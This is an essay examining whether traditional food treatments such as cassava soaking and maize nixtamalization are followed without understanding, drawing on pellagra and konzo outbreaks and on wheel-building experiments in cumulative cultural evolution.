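*Domestication and Diversity in Manioc (Manihot esculenta Crantz ssp. esculenta, Euphorbiaceae)* (Rival and McKey, 2008) reviews detailed studies of Makushi, Palikur and Wayãpi growers of cassava (manioc) in the Guianas, in northern South America. The growers normally plant pieces of stem, which produce genetic copies of the parent. But ants also bury cassava seeds, and seedlings come up by themselves when people clear a field.

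The growers watch these seedlings closely and let many grow. At harvest they process the roots, and if they like the yield and quality, they cut up the stem and replant it. They assign most of the new plants to a named variety that the plants resemble, and give a few a name of their own. This is a sensible way to experiment, since the growers lose very little on a bad seedling and a good one can supply cuttings for years.

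However, growers can also improve a crop without knowing why their methods work. When Palikur farmers weed their fields, they are more likely to pull up small cassava seedlings than large ones. The small ones tend to be more inbred, so weeding leaves a genetically healthier group of plants.

Bitter cassava may have come about in a similar way. McKey and colleagues describe a theory in which people who only boil their cassava have to choose plants with little cyanide, while people who grate and wash it can plant whatever yields best. Cyanide improves yields by keeping pests away, so the crop could become more poisonous without anyone wanting it to.

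One hypothesis is that people first grated *sweet* cassava to make food that would keep, and that the bitter varieties appeared later. If that is right, people already had the basic treatment and did not need to invent it to remove poison. McKey and colleagues warn that researchers still know little about how sweet and bitter varieties are related.

In *Why “Bitter” Cassava?*, Wilson and Dufour (2002) compared yields in ten Tukanoan gardens and a control garden, and found that bitter, high-cyanide cassava produced more. Yet Tukanoan women choose varieties mostly for the food they want to make, according to *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop* (Wilson and Dufour 2017). Wilson and Dufour suggest that the women can ignore yield because earlier growers had already selected productive plants.

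This is a guess about the past, but it shows how people could forget a good reason for a practice after adopting it. A visitor who asked why the women grow bitter cassava might hear only about bread and drinks, and wrongly conclude that nobody had ever chosen it for its yield.

The evidence on breeding shows that many Amazonian growers observe carefully and experiment when they can see the results at harvest. It doesn't show that they know about slow cyanide poisoning, which gives no such feedback.

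*How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes an American expedition that got lost trying to cross Panama in 1854 after ignoring advice from the local Cuna people. The 27 men repeatedly made themselves ill by eating toxic plants and animals, and six died of starvation or poisoning. This is good evidence that clever newcomers can't quickly replace inherited knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the Cuna understood why their own methods worked, and they may have understood them very well.

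### Reasons that are wrong but useful

Henrich and Henrich studied food taboos in Fiji in 2010. The best-known of these taboos forbids pregnant women to eat shark. DirectedEvolution, relying on a review of Henrich's book, reports that women explained the rule by saying a child might be born with shark skin. The actual danger is chemicals in the shark that can harm an unborn baby.

The women's explanation is wrong about the skin but right that eating shark could hurt the baby. A woman who believes it knows what to avoid and when. It is less useful for judging a fish that the taboo doesn't mention, since a smooth-skinned fish could contain the same poison.

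DirectedEvolution suggests that the women may know the real reason and tell the story about skin anyway, much as parents tell children that a funny face will stick. This is possible, but we would need evidence. Researchers could test it by asking women about unfamiliar fish. If the women were worried about poison, they should avoid a fish that had made other people ill, whatever its skin was like.

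People who give a strange explanation may have others too. Rival and McKey note that the Makushi think of the cassava plant as a kind of person with a "spirit owner". Makushi growers also judge its roots by their quality, and evidently see no conflict between the two.

Henrich describes a hunting practice that might depend on hunters believing a wrong explanation for it. Naskapi hunters in Labrador, Canada, heated the shoulder blade of a caribou over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Henrich suggests that this worked by making their choices random, so that the caribou couldn't learn which places to avoid. Hunters who stopped believing in the bone might have gone back to their favourite spots and caught less. To confirm this explanation, we would have to compare the success of hunters who used the bone with that of hunters who chose for themselves.

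### What does "not knowing why" mean?

When people say that the Tukanoans don't know why their cassava treatment works, they may mean that the Tukanoans don't know the chemistry, have no useful reason for the steps, or copy the steps blindly. These claims need different evidence, and the first doesn't imply the others.

Nobody in this debate disputes that the Tukanoans traditionally didn't know the chemistry behind their food practices. But that is a very weak claim, because most people who bake with yeast couldn't explain fermentation either. Henrich himself writes that even nuclear engineers rely on technology they don't fully understand.

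Cooks have useful reasons for grating and washing, which make the food less bitter and safer to eat that day and are also part of making bread. They have a reason for resting it too, but that reason concerns taste and texture, not illness. Maize provides stronger evidence that people can lack any useful reason for a practice. Cooks who added wood ash to maize, which prevents a serious disease, told interviewers that it was just their "custom" and wasn't necessary.

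A reason based on taste protects people only as long as the tasty method is also the safe one. Suppose a trader sold the Tukanoans a powder that gave unrested bread the right sourness and texture within an hour. A cook who cared only about taste and texture would have no reason to keep waiting two days, and she might leave more cyanide in the food. A cook who knew about slow poisoning would ask what else the waiting did, while one who trusted tradition completely would keep waiting even though she couldn't explain why.

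The claim about blind copying is the hardest to test, because all three cooks do the same thing until something changes. Completely blind copying is unlikely among the Tukanoans, because they discuss the quality of each other's bread and choose their varieties with a particular food in mind. But this evidence is indirect, and a person can judge bread critically while taking the recipe on trust.

Researchers could test this more safely with sweet cassava than by selling people a powder. If cooks also rest the pulp when they make bread from sweet roots, they probably do it for taste or out of habit. If they rest only the bitter kind, they probably think the wait has something to do with the poison. Researchers could then offer the cooks sweet-cassava bread that tasted just as good without the wait, and see who still insisted on resting the pulp.

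## What happens when a food spreads without its treatment?

When a food spreads without its treatment, people who eat little else can become seriously ill. Maize is the clearest example. Europeans took the crop home from the Americas but not the habit of cooking it with lime or ash, and many poor people who lived on it later died of a vitamin deficiency. In Africa, most of the communities where cassava caused outbreaks of paralysis did have a treatment, but they cut it short because they were hungry or needed money.

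The spread of crops is a rough natural test of how much a tradition's followers know. Growers who know what a treatment prevents can warn newcomers about it. If they know only that the treatment makes good dough, a newcomer who doesn't want dough has no reason to copy it. The test is rough because newcomers may ignore a warning or never ask for one.

### Maize without lime

Cooks in Mexico and Central America simmer dried maize in water with wood ash or mineral lime, leave it to soak and then rinse it. This process, nixtamalization, loosens the tough skins and helps the ground maize hold together as dough. It also frees niacin (vitamin B3), which in untreated maize is mostly in a form the gut can hardly absorb.

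A cook can see what lime does to the skins and the dough, but not what it does to the niacin. Europeans ground their maize in mills and boiled the meal into porridge, so they didn't need a dough for tortillas, and the lime would have looked like unnecessary work.

People who get far too little niacin develop pellagra, which causes a rash, diarrhoea, dementia and eventually death. The physician Gaspar Casal described it among poor peasants in northern Spain in 1735. It later became common in northern Italy, where many peasants lived on polenta, and an official count in 1881 found about 100,000 Italians with the disease. In the United States, about three million people had pellagra between 1906 and 1940 and about 100,000 died of it, most of them in the South.

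Many American doctors thought pellagra was infectious. Joseph Goldberger, whom the US Public Health Service put in charge of the problem in 1914, noticed that the inmates of asylums and orphanages got it but the staff didn't. He arranged for two Mississippi orphanages to serve more milk, eggs, meat and beans, and the disease almost disappeared there.

In 1915, Goldberger tried to produce pellagra by diet alone. Eleven healthy prisoners in Mississippi, whom the governor had promised to pardon, ate mostly maize, white flour, rice, sugar and pork fat. Within about six months, at least six of them had the rash. The next year, Goldberger and some colleagues injected themselves with patients' blood and swallowed patients' scabs, urine and faeces, but none of them got pellagra.

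These experiments are strong evidence that a poor diet caused the disease, but Goldberger never compared treated maize with untreated maize. He died in 1929 without knowing which nutrient was missing. Conrad Elvehjem's work in 1937 showed that it was niacin.

Goldberger and the economist Edgar Sydenstricker also surveyed mill villages in South Carolina and found that pellagra became rarer as household income rose. Richer families ate untreated maize too, but they could afford milk and fresh meat. These foods contain niacin and an amino acid that the body can turn into niacin. Untreated maize was therefore dangerous mainly to people who ate little else.

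The timing also suggests that the missing lime wasn't the whole cause. Southerners had eaten untreated maize for generations before doctors reported large numbers of cases in the early 1900s. Doctors may have overlooked earlier cases. But by the time of those reports, many tenant farmers were growing cotton right up to their doors, which left little room for a garden or a cow, and new mills were removing the most nutritious part of the kernel.

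We can't divide the deaths between poverty and the missing lime, because most victims would not have fallen ill without both. Either treated maize or a more varied diet would probably have saved most of them.

Some Southerners did treat maize with lye, a strong alkali, to make hominy. They had copied the treatment as a recipe for that one dish and had no reason to think their everyday cornbread needed it. People who treated maize could pass on the method but not the most important reason for it, which fits what maize cooks told interviewers, that adding ash was just their custom.

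### What is konzo?

The neuropsychologist Michael Boivin, in an article from the Fogarty International Center, says that the Portuguese brought bitter cassava from the Amazon to the Congo basin in 1558. African cooks now make it safer in several ways, including soaking it for days and drying it in the sun.

People who eat cassava that still contains too much cyanide can get konzo, a permanent paralysis of the legs that usually sets in within a week. It mostly affects women and children. Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, counted 6,788 cases reported up to 2009, including 3,459 in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 2,404 in Mozambique. The true number is probably much higher. One unofficial estimate put it at 100,000 in the Democratic Republic of Congo alone in 2000.

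The evidence that cyanide causes konzo comes mainly from comparing communities. Nzwalo and Cliff point out that no other source of cyanide is known to cause the same damage. Diet seems to matter too. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* describes outbreaks in three countries where people of the same ethnic group living only 5 km away had almost no konzo. The unaffected people in Mozambique lived near the sea and those in Tanzania near Lake Victoria, so they could eat fish, which helps the body break down cyanide. They may also have depended less on badly processed cassava, so the comparison can't show how much the fish mattered.

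### Did people in Mozambique forget the treatment?

In August 1981, a health post in northern Mozambique reported that about 30 women and children had paralysed legs. Hans Rosling, the district's chief doctor, went to investigate.

A reader's comment on Mercier and Morin's article quotes the account Rosling gave decades later in his book *Factfulness*. He wrote that everyone had always known cassava needed three days of processing. After a terrible harvest, the government paid record prices for processed cassava, and poor farmers sold everything they had. They came home so hungry that they ate unprocessed roots straight from the fields.

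The medical papers support the part about hunger but not the part about selling. In *Nutritionsepidemiologi*, a 1988 article in Swedish, Rosling writes that families normally dried the roots in the sun for two months, not three days. In 1981, drought killed their maize and beans. They left the cassava in the ground as long as they could, hoping for rain, and when they had nothing else left they dug it up and ate it without drying it. He doesn't mention anyone selling cassava.

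Tylleskär (2017, *Molekylärantropologisk forskning om konzo ad modum Hans Rosling*) also writes that people skipped the long drying once they became too hungry. Some farmers may also have sold cassava, but high prices are better documented as a cause of konzo in Zaire, where Rosling later worked. Rosling may have combined his memories of the two places.

In either version, people in Mozambique knew how to treat cassava but skipped the treatment, so the outbreak is not evidence that they had lost the knowledge or that cassava had reached them without it.

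The villagers had also noticed something was wrong with the food. According to Rosling's 1988 article, most families had suffered typical symptoms of cyanide poisoning a few hours after eating. One elderly villager reportedly told the investigators at the start that the disease had come because the rain had not washed the cassava.

But the local leaders who helped to search for patients had never heard of the paralysis. Villagers knew the method and probably knew one good reason for it, that undried cassava could make them sick for a day. They probably didn't know the more important reason, that it could cripple them.

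It is unclear whether knowing that reason would have changed what they did. The search covered about 500,000 people in five weeks and found 1,102 cases, so most people in the area escaped paralysis, but all of them needed to eat. The Pulitzer Center's *Poverty Plus a Poisonous Plant Blamed for Paralysis in Rural Africa* (2017) quotes Marie Kavumbu, a Congolese mother who has three sons with konzo and knows that cassava caused it. Her neighbours give the family unsoaked roots, and she eats them because "we haven't eaten for two days and we cannot wait."

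War can have the same effect as drought. Families in Mozambique's Mogincual district normally dried cassava for one to three weeks to make it less poisonous. After fleeing the fighting of 1992, many returned too late to plant anything else, and in 1993 they harvested their cassava early and often ate it the same day. Farmers had also taken up new, more poisonous bitter varieties, partly because monkeys and wild pigs left them alone. ENN's *Konzo Associated with War in Mozambique* reports that 30 in every 1,000 people in the badly affected area had konzo.

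*Konzo and continuing cyanide intoxication from cassava in Mozambique* (2011) reports a total of over 600 konzo cases in 1992–93 and over 100 more in 2005. It links all of Mozambique's large epidemics to agricultural crises.

### The road to Kinshasa

The best evidence on market pressure comes from Banea, Poulter and Rosling, in *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*. They compared villages in Bandundu, a region with konzo, with villages in neighbouring Bas-Zaire, which had none. Women in Bandundu had traditionally soaked their roots for four or five nights. In 1975 a new highway opened to Kinshasa, the capital, and traders began arriving in lorries. They asked for roots soaked for only two or three nights, because roots soaked longer were softer and broke up on the journey.

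Women then shortened the soaking further, sometimes to a single night. When Banea and colleagues asked 50 of them why, 58% said they wanted to sell more cassava. Nearly all said they spent three nights soaking the roots they ate at home. But in group discussions, women said that during the dry season most families often ate the roots meant for sale, and they knew these caused vomiting, dizziness and headaches.

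In Bas-Zaire, all 20 women interviewed soaked their roots for at least four nights, and nearly all gave a minimum number of days as a test of readiness. None of the women in Bandundu mentioned a minimum, and they judged readiness by bubbles, floating roots or softness.

The difference between the regions may not be due only to Bas-Zaire's strict rule and Bandundu's reliance on women's judgement. Women in Bas-Zaire were also less poor, and their main dish was chikwangue, a steamed loaf that they could make only from soft, well-soaked roots. Bandundu's main dish was fufu, a porridge that cooks could make from short-soaked roots. As with the Tukanoans' bread, the food that people wanted to eat may have kept the treatment in place.

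Banea and colleagues also asked two women in a konzo-affected village to make flour using three shortcuts, then measured how much cyanide the flour could release. The safe limit is 10 mg per kilogram of flour.

| Form of the roots | Soaking time | Drying time in the sun | Cyanide per kg of dry flour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 24 hours | 4 days | 115 mg |
| Pounded into small pieces | 24 hours | About 6 hours | 26 mg |
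| Pounded into small pieces | 45 hours | 8 hours | 185 mg |

The pieces soaked for longest made the most poisonous flour, though a sensible cook would have guessed the opposite. Banea and colleagues think this is because these pieces were soft and dried quickly, which stopped the enzyme before it had finished. The firmer pieces stayed damp, so the enzyme kept working.

This is a good argument for following a proven recipe exactly, even for people who understand roughly why it works. Banea and colleagues suggest that health workers in Bandundu could simply tell people to "stick to grandmother's methods". They add that this advice may not be enough where bitter cassava is new.

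### When the old method is not enough

Bitter cassava may have spread in parts of Africa without an adequate treatment. ECHO quotes a suggestion that people there began with sweet cassava, for which sun-drying was good enough. When they switched to more productive bitter varieties, they kept the old method and were no longer safe. *Making cassava flour safe using the wetting method* reports that sun-drying leaves about a third of the main poison in the flour.

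People who faithfully copied their grandmothers would have had no protection against this change. A cook who knew that drying removed a poison would at least have had a reason to ask whether the new variety needed more of it. Drought can cause a similar problem, because plants short of water produce more poison. Nzwalo and Cliff write that the concentration may rise so high that the usual treatment no longer removes enough.

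Cooks respond to poisoning they can feel. When people in Mozambique become ill during a drought, village women switch from sun-drying cassava roots to fermenting them in heaps. Heap fermentation leaves about a sixth of the poison, compared with a third for sun-drying, but that is still enough to cause konzo.

Some people with konzo did not know that cassava had caused it. Global Health NOW's *Bitter Harvest* (2016) describes Kasenya Sanika Ruffin, who lives in the Kahemba area of the Democratic Republic of Congo and walks with a severe limp because of the disease. Like most people there, he blamed sorcery until around 1998, when a doctor showed him photographs of other patients and told him that they too had eaten bitter cassava. Women in the area do soak their roots, so people could follow the treatment without knowing that it prevents konzo.

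Bonmarin, Nunga and Perea (2002) surveyed Kahemba after an outbreak in 1996 and found 237 people with konzo. They reported that people processed cassava the same way in every village and had not changed their method over time, which is evidence against shortcuts as the cause. However, women in Bandundu regarded short soaking as shameful and seldom admitted to it in individual interviews, so a survey could easily miss it. The roots might also have become more poisonous, or the rest of the diet might have got worse.

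### What killed Burke and Wills?

In 1861, after crossing Australia, the explorers Robert O'Hara Burke and William John Wills were stranded with a companion, John King, at Cooper Creek in the interior. They were running out of food, and the local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern with hard, seed-like spore cases.

The explorers later found the plant and began grinding its spore cases into flour themselves. They ate large amounts of it but kept getting weaker. Wills wrote near the end that "starvation on nardoo is by no means very unpleasant" except for the weakness. He and Burke died within days of each other. King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived until a rescue party found him in September.

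In 1994, John Earl and Barry McCleary proposed that nardoo had poisoned the explorers. Nardoo contains large amounts of thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and severe B1 deficiency causes beriberi, which weakens the legs and can stop the heart. They argued that the Yandruwandha's way of preparing nardoo reduced the enzyme's effect, and that the explorers had left out important steps.

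This explanation fits Wills's description of his weakness, and nardoo has poisoned sheep in the same way. But the men had been short of food for months and had walked across a continent and most of the way back. Starvation, exhaustion and scurvy could also have made them too weak to stand, and nobody examined the bodies in time to tell. Beriberi may well have contributed, but we can't say it killed them.

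King's survival doesn't settle the matter. He ate nardoo that the Yandruwandha had prepared, but they also gave him fish and shelter. Burke and Wills might have lived if they had accepted more of that help, even with badly prepared nardoo. (Burke had at one point driven away people who brought them fish.)

Of all these cases, nardoo comes closest to copying a product without its treatment. The explorers had eaten the finished cakes and knew which plant they came from, but they guessed the rest. We can't infer from their mistake what the Yandruwandha knew. The Yandruwandha may have known exactly why they prepared nardoo as they did, and the explorers may have failed to ask.

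### Which traditions do we hear about?

Writers on cultural evolution choose examples like maize and cassava because scientists have found that the treatments work. A custom that does nothing is less interesting to write about, and few scientists would spend years looking for its benefit.

Suppose a region has 100 food customs that nobody can explain, of which five prevent a serious disease, 85 do nothing and ten do harm. A writer who collects only the five successes could give the impression that unexplained customs are nearly always wise, even though a custom picked at random would be twice as likely to harm people as to protect them. Nobody knows the real numbers, so we can't judge from a famous success how far to trust the next custom we don't understand.

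The same selection affects stories about people who drop a treatment. We hear about pellagra because it killed people. Farmers in the Andes eat some bitter potatoes with clay, which binds the poison. Potatoes spread around the world without the clay and caused no comparable epidemic. The varieties that spread contain little poison, so most people who eat them don't need the clay.

Following a tradition can also kill people. The Fore people of Papua New Guinea used to eat their dead relatives at funerals, out of love and respect. This spread kuru, a fatal brain disease that killed more than 2,500 people. Most of them were women and children, who were more likely to eat the brain. Fore elders said their people had adopted the practice from neighbours only a few generations earlier.

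Kuru usually appears years, and sometimes decades, after the infected meal, so the Fore had little chance of connecting the two. Like Ruffin and his neighbours in Kahemba, they blamed sorcery. Henrich argues that people should trust tradition when the harm from abandoning it would be slow and hard to trace. Kuru was also slow and hard to trace, but it came from following tradition, so a young woman who trusted her elders would have been in more danger than one who refused to eat.

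## Can a technique improve when nobody understands it?

A technique can improve while the people improving it understand it only partly. In the best-known experiment on this question, students built faster and faster wheels but got no better at predicting which wheels would be fast. Two later versions of the experiment showed signs that understanding grew along with speed. Researchers still disagree about how much the improvement depends on understanding.

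The cassava and maize cases don't show whether a technique can improve without being understood, because nobody recorded how cooks developed the treatments. The first woman to soak cassava roots for days may have known why it worked, even if her great-granddaughters didn't. To answer the question, researchers need to watch a technique improve and test people's understanding along the way.

### A wheel with four weights

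Maxime Derex, who studies cultural evolution, tested this question with three colleagues in Lille and published the results in 2019. They gave 140 French students five tries each at getting a wheel to roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes in a cross, and each spoke carried a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, which makes 20,736 possible arrangements. Students chose the positions with sliders on a computer, and an experimenter then moved the real weights and released the wheel.

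A wheel is easier to turn (it has a lower moment of inertia) if its weights sit close to the axle, just as a hammer is easier to swing if you hold it near the head. Placing the top weight farther out than the others raises the wheel's centre of mass above the axle, and the weight helps to turn the wheel as it falls forward. But moving a weight outwards also makes the wheel harder to turn, so the fastest wheels are a compromise between the two effects. One good arrangement has three weights close to the axle and the top one a little farther out.

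The students worked in chains of five. Everyone after the first saw the previous student's last two arrangements and how fast the wheel had gone with each. Students earned money for their own wheels and for the first two wheels of the next person in the chain, so they had a reason to pass on useful arrangements.

After their five tries, students took a test in which they looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. The wheels differed in moment of inertia in five pairs and in balance in the other five.

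### Faster wheels, flat scores

In half of the 28 chains, students passed on only their arrangements. The average speed on a student's last try rose from 124 metres per hour in the first generation to 146 in the fifth, closing nearly three-quarters of the gap to the fastest possible speed of about 154. Average test scores stayed near 4.5 out of 10.

Derex slightly overstated the students' ignorance when he said in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that "they had no clue about why it works." On both kinds of question, they beat the 3.3 average expected from guessing at random among three answers. They also seldom tinkered at random. When they built an unbalanced wheel, they tended to put the extra weight towards the top and the downhill side, where it helps. Olivier Morin, one of the two critics of the cassava story, made this point to Scientific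 American, and the Lille team accepts that such hunches certainly sped up the improvement.

The experiment therefore tested whether a technique can improve without *growing* understanding, which is a weaker claim than improvement without any understanding. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* cites it more carefully, as evidence that culture can accumulate without *accurate* causal understanding. Whether understanding stayed flat is also a bit uncertain, because the results are compatible with scores rising by about one point over the whole chain or falling by slightly more.

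Wheels can get faster even if nobody learns why, because each student starts from two wheels with known speeds. A student can begin with the faster one, move a weight or two and keep the change if it helps. If enough students do this, the slow arrangements disappear.

Random guessing can also produce a good result in a problem this small. Each chain had 25 tries, and the best of 25 randomly chosen arrangements would on average be among the fastest 4% of possible arrangements. A useful comparison would be a computer program that moved weights at random and kept any change that increased the speed. If the program did as well as the students, their hunches can't have mattered much.

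### What does a theory do for the next person?

In the other 14 chains, each student also left the next one a written theory of up to 340 characters, which had to begin "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". Speed rose about as much as it had without theories. Test scores barely changed overall, although they rose slightly more per generation than in the chains without theories.

Most of the theories weren't very good. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 read that the weights should be close to the axle and 17 read something correct about balance. Only six received a theory that covered both, and the other 18 got nothing useful. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about what a good explanation would do.

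Students who inherited a correct but incomplete theory tended not to explore beyond it. Those who had read about keeping the weights close to the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better than other students on the test questions about inertia and worse on the ones about balance. Students with a theory about balance showed the opposite pattern.

The likely reason is that the theory affected what they tried. Some students who had inherited no theory happened to build only balanced wheels, so they couldn't learn what changing the balance did, and their test scores were uneven in the same way.

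This narrowing didn't slow the chains down, perhaps because students' gains on one aspect of the wheel offset their losses on the other. The Lille team suspects that a half-correct theory would do more harm with something like a bow, where many features matter at once. That is reasonable, but the experiment couldn't test it because the wheel had only two important features.

In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration* (2025), Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues looked more closely at inherited theories, using the same kind of wheel but no chains. They gave each of 160 people one of four theories from the earlier experiment and gave another 40 people none. The misleading theory was that the wheel goes faster when the horizontal weights are closer to the axle than the vertical ones. Everyone then had five tries, chose an arrangement for a bonus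 round and wrote down their own theory.

| Theory received | Wrote that theory at the end | Wrote it without having received any |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (inertia and balance) | 45% | 0% |
| Inertia only | 63% | 43% |
| Balance only | 45% | 18% |
| Misleading | 30% | 0% |

Nearly a third of the people who received the misleading theory still wrote it down at the end, although they had seen it only briefly and had since had five chances to find out that it was wrong. People in every group tried almost five different arrangements in their five tries, but those with a theory mostly tried arrangements that fitted it. Since they still found faster wheels that way, they had little reason to doubt the theory.

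Engineers can get stuck like this too. Derex and colleagues describe early gas turbines in which each blade was attached too close to the hot part. The disc carrying the blades overheated, so engineers made it from a steel that was heavy, expensive and less reliable. Almost a decade passed before they solved the problem by moving the attachment point farther from the heat.

People who received the correct theory or the one about inertia built faster wheels than people with no theory. The theory about balance didn't help, because it led people to push weights so far out that the wheel often failed to complete a full turn. These results suggest that explanations can help, and that written theories failed to speed up the original chains because too few of them were good.

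People in the group without a theory also learned something from the wheel itself. Only 10% of them wrote a theory about inertia before seeing it roll, but 43% did after five tries. In the original experiment, students took the test only after their tries, so the test couldn't detect this kind of learning. The first and fifth students in each chain may have learned much the same things from scratch, each about as much as five tries can teach. If so, their understanding didn't build up from one student to the next as the speed did.

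### Was the test unfair?

The Lille result challenged the view of the psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon, who think that technology improves largely through technical reasoning, an individual's ability to reason about the physical properties of objects and tools. On this view, someone who inherits a fast wheel works out why it might be fast and uses that to improve it, as well as copying and tinkering.

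*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes a possible flaw the Lyon group found in the ten-question test. "No difference" was never the right answer. Students may have assumed that each of the three answers would be right about equally often, and so chosen "no difference" about a third of the time. A student who did that couldn't have scored more than about 7 out of 10, however well they understood the wheel.

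This is a fair criticism, but it doesn't fully explain why the scores stayed flat. The "no difference" option would have lowered scores in every generation, so it could have made a rise harder to see but not cancelled it out. Choosing it could also reflect a real misunderstanding. A student who thinks that only inertia matters ought to answer "no difference" if two wheels differ only in balance, and the test should count that as a mistake.

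In an experiment published in 2021, the Lyon group built their own wheel, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without the "no difference" option, and added a control group who never used the wheel. The wheels got faster over the generations, and understanding rose too. People who had worked with the wheel also understood it better than the control group did.

Understanding can grow as a technique improves, but it may not cause the improvement. Later students inherit faster wheels and may learn from them what a fast wheel looks like. A student who has seen several compact wheels do well could pick the compact wheel in a test without knowing why it is faster.

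*Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* describes a further experiment in which people received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors. The system still improved, even though missing information should make improvement harder if it comes from copying and keeping what works. People's understanding also rose, and their solutions became more alike over the generations. The researchers concluded that people were using technical reasoning to reconstruct what they hadn't received.

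The growing similarity is weak evidence for this. As *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* points out, we should expect groups tuning a fixed design to end up with similar solutions, because only a few arrangements are very good. This has happened in experiments with paper planes and spaghetti towers. The improvement despite missing information is more interesting, but people can fill gaps by trial and error if they can test what they build.

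### Building wheels and comparing them

In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) report a third version with 90 people at the University of Gothenburg. Everyone worked in chains of five and wrote theories. In some chains, the experimenter also asked people to explain their reasoning aloud as they worked. In others, people passed on their two best arrangements instead of their last two. Neither change made a clear difference.

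Högberg and colleagues used the ten pairs of wheels from Lille but removed the "no difference" option. Speed rose again, but test scores rose only slightly and were unrelated to speed. If the option had been the main reason test scores stayed flat in Lille, they should have risen more clearly without it. The longer tests may have mattered more in Lyon, or the experiments may have differed partly by chance.

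| | Lille (2019) | Lyon (2021) | Gothenburg (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 10 | 24 in each of two tests | 10 |
| "No difference" option | Yes | No | No |
| Pay for fast wheels | Yes | No | No |
| Wheel speed | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Test scores | Flat | Rose | Rose slightly |

The researchers also scored each written theory from 0 to 4 for how much correct information it contained, and this average did rise, by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations. Better theories tended to accompany faster wheels, but people who wrote good theories did no better on the test than people who wrote bad ones.

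Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measures the wrong thing, because people practise building wheels but then have to compare wheels that somebody else has built. Their objection has some merit, since a woman who makes excellent cassava bread might do badly in a quiz about how two strangers' loaves turned out.

However, the theory scores may overstate understanding, because everyone after the first person in a chain had read their predecessor's theory and could repeat it without understanding it. In the 2025 experiment, nearly half of the people who received the correct theory wrote a correct one at the end, while nobody in the group without a theory did. The rising scores in Gothenburg could therefore be another case of people copying something that works. Speed and theory quality also both rose along the chains, so we would expect some correlation between them even if neither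 affected the other. A better test would ask people to apply their theory to a wheel they hadn't seen, such as one with six spokes or one that started in a different position.

If people do understand the theories they inherit, explanations can improve as tools do. O'Madagain and Tomasello imagine arrow makers who believe that hawk feathers are best because hawks fly fast. Someone in the next generation realises that the feathers work because they form a spiral on the shaft, and that twisted turkey feathers would work even better. The theories in Gothenburg may have improved like this, at least for a while. They got worse in the fifth generation, probably because those participants knew that nobody would read what they wrote.

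Högberg and colleagues also doubt that any version of the experiment has much to do with how early humans developed bows or boats. Participants moved sliders on a screen and never touched the wheel. Some didn't notice at first that there was a real wheel in front of them.

### Do bow makers know how bows work?

The Hadza of northern Tanzania know their technology much better than any student knew the wheel. They hunt with powerful bows that they make themselves. Over 95% of Hadza men own one, and boys start making their own from about the age of three. In 2021, Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood published the results of interviews with 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, from five camps. (Boyd was also one of the researchers behind the Lille experiment.)

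According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies*, the interviewers asked how small changes to a bow would affect the speed of the arrow or the noise of the shot. One question was about draw weight, the force it takes to pull the string, and another was about brace height, the distance between the string and the inside of the bow. A heavier draw weight makes the arrow faster but the bow harder to pull. A greater brace height can make the bow quieter, but it usually slows the arrow because the string pushes it over a shorter distance.

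The bow makers understood some of the mechanical trade-offs in a bow but not others. Some of their design choices seemed to follow custom rather than a judgement about performance. No bow maker knew significantly more about the mechanics than the rest, and older men knew no more than younger ones.

Decades of hunting may have added so little because a 15-year-old Hadza has already been making bows for about 12 years, and most of what a person can learn from using a bow may come before that age. The objection from Gothenburg applies here too. A man may feel with his hands when a bow needs more wood removed and still struggle to answer a general question about draw weight.

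The interviews are good evidence that people can *maintain* a sophisticated technology they only partly understand. In ASU News, Boyd draws the stronger conclusion that complex technologies can also *evolve* this way. The interviews don't establish that, because they show what today's bow makers know, not what the people who improved the bow understood. Someone may have understood brace height very well, settled on a good one and passed on only the measurement.

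Violins provide more direct evidence, because old instruments survive and researchers can measure how they changed. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* describes a study of the holes that let air flow out of the instrument. Over several centuries, makers of the violin and its ancestors went from round holes to f-shaped ones, which doubled the efficiency of the air resonance. In the next two centuries the holes grew about 30% longer, and the power rose by about another 60%. The pace of change is consistent with makers copying each other slightly inaccurately and people keeping the instruments that sounded stronger, but it doesn't rule out that some makers experimented on purpose.

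### Tuning a design and inventing one

The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd, who defend the Lille experiment, insist that they never claimed reasoning plays no part. They claim only that a technology can improve without its users coming to understand it better. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015), they had found that reasoning was important for producing innovations, and that groups could make more complex virtual objects than any isolated person could in the same time. The Lyon group accepts that people learn from each other and that this helps technology to accumulate.

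Derex makes a more important concession in his later paper, *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, where he distinguishes tuning an existing design from adding a new physical effect to it. Early bicycles had pedals fixed to the front wheel, so makers tuned the design by building ever larger front wheels, which carried the rider farther with each turn. They stopped when the bicycles became dangerously unstable. The chain drive then let riders go fast on a small wheel.

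Tuning a technique takes so little understanding that even homing pigeons can do it. In one experiment, researchers had pigeons fly home in pairs and kept replacing the more experienced bird with a new one. The routes became more direct over the generations, and these pairs eventually did better than pairs that stayed together.

Inventing is harder, because a new effect may be useless on its own. A springy branch is no use to a hunter until somebody combines it with a string and an arrow. Derex thinks people probably need causal or technical reasoning to see the possibility and to keep working on it until it becomes useful. In all three wheel experiments, people tuned a finished design, so the results can't show how much understanding it took to invent the bow.

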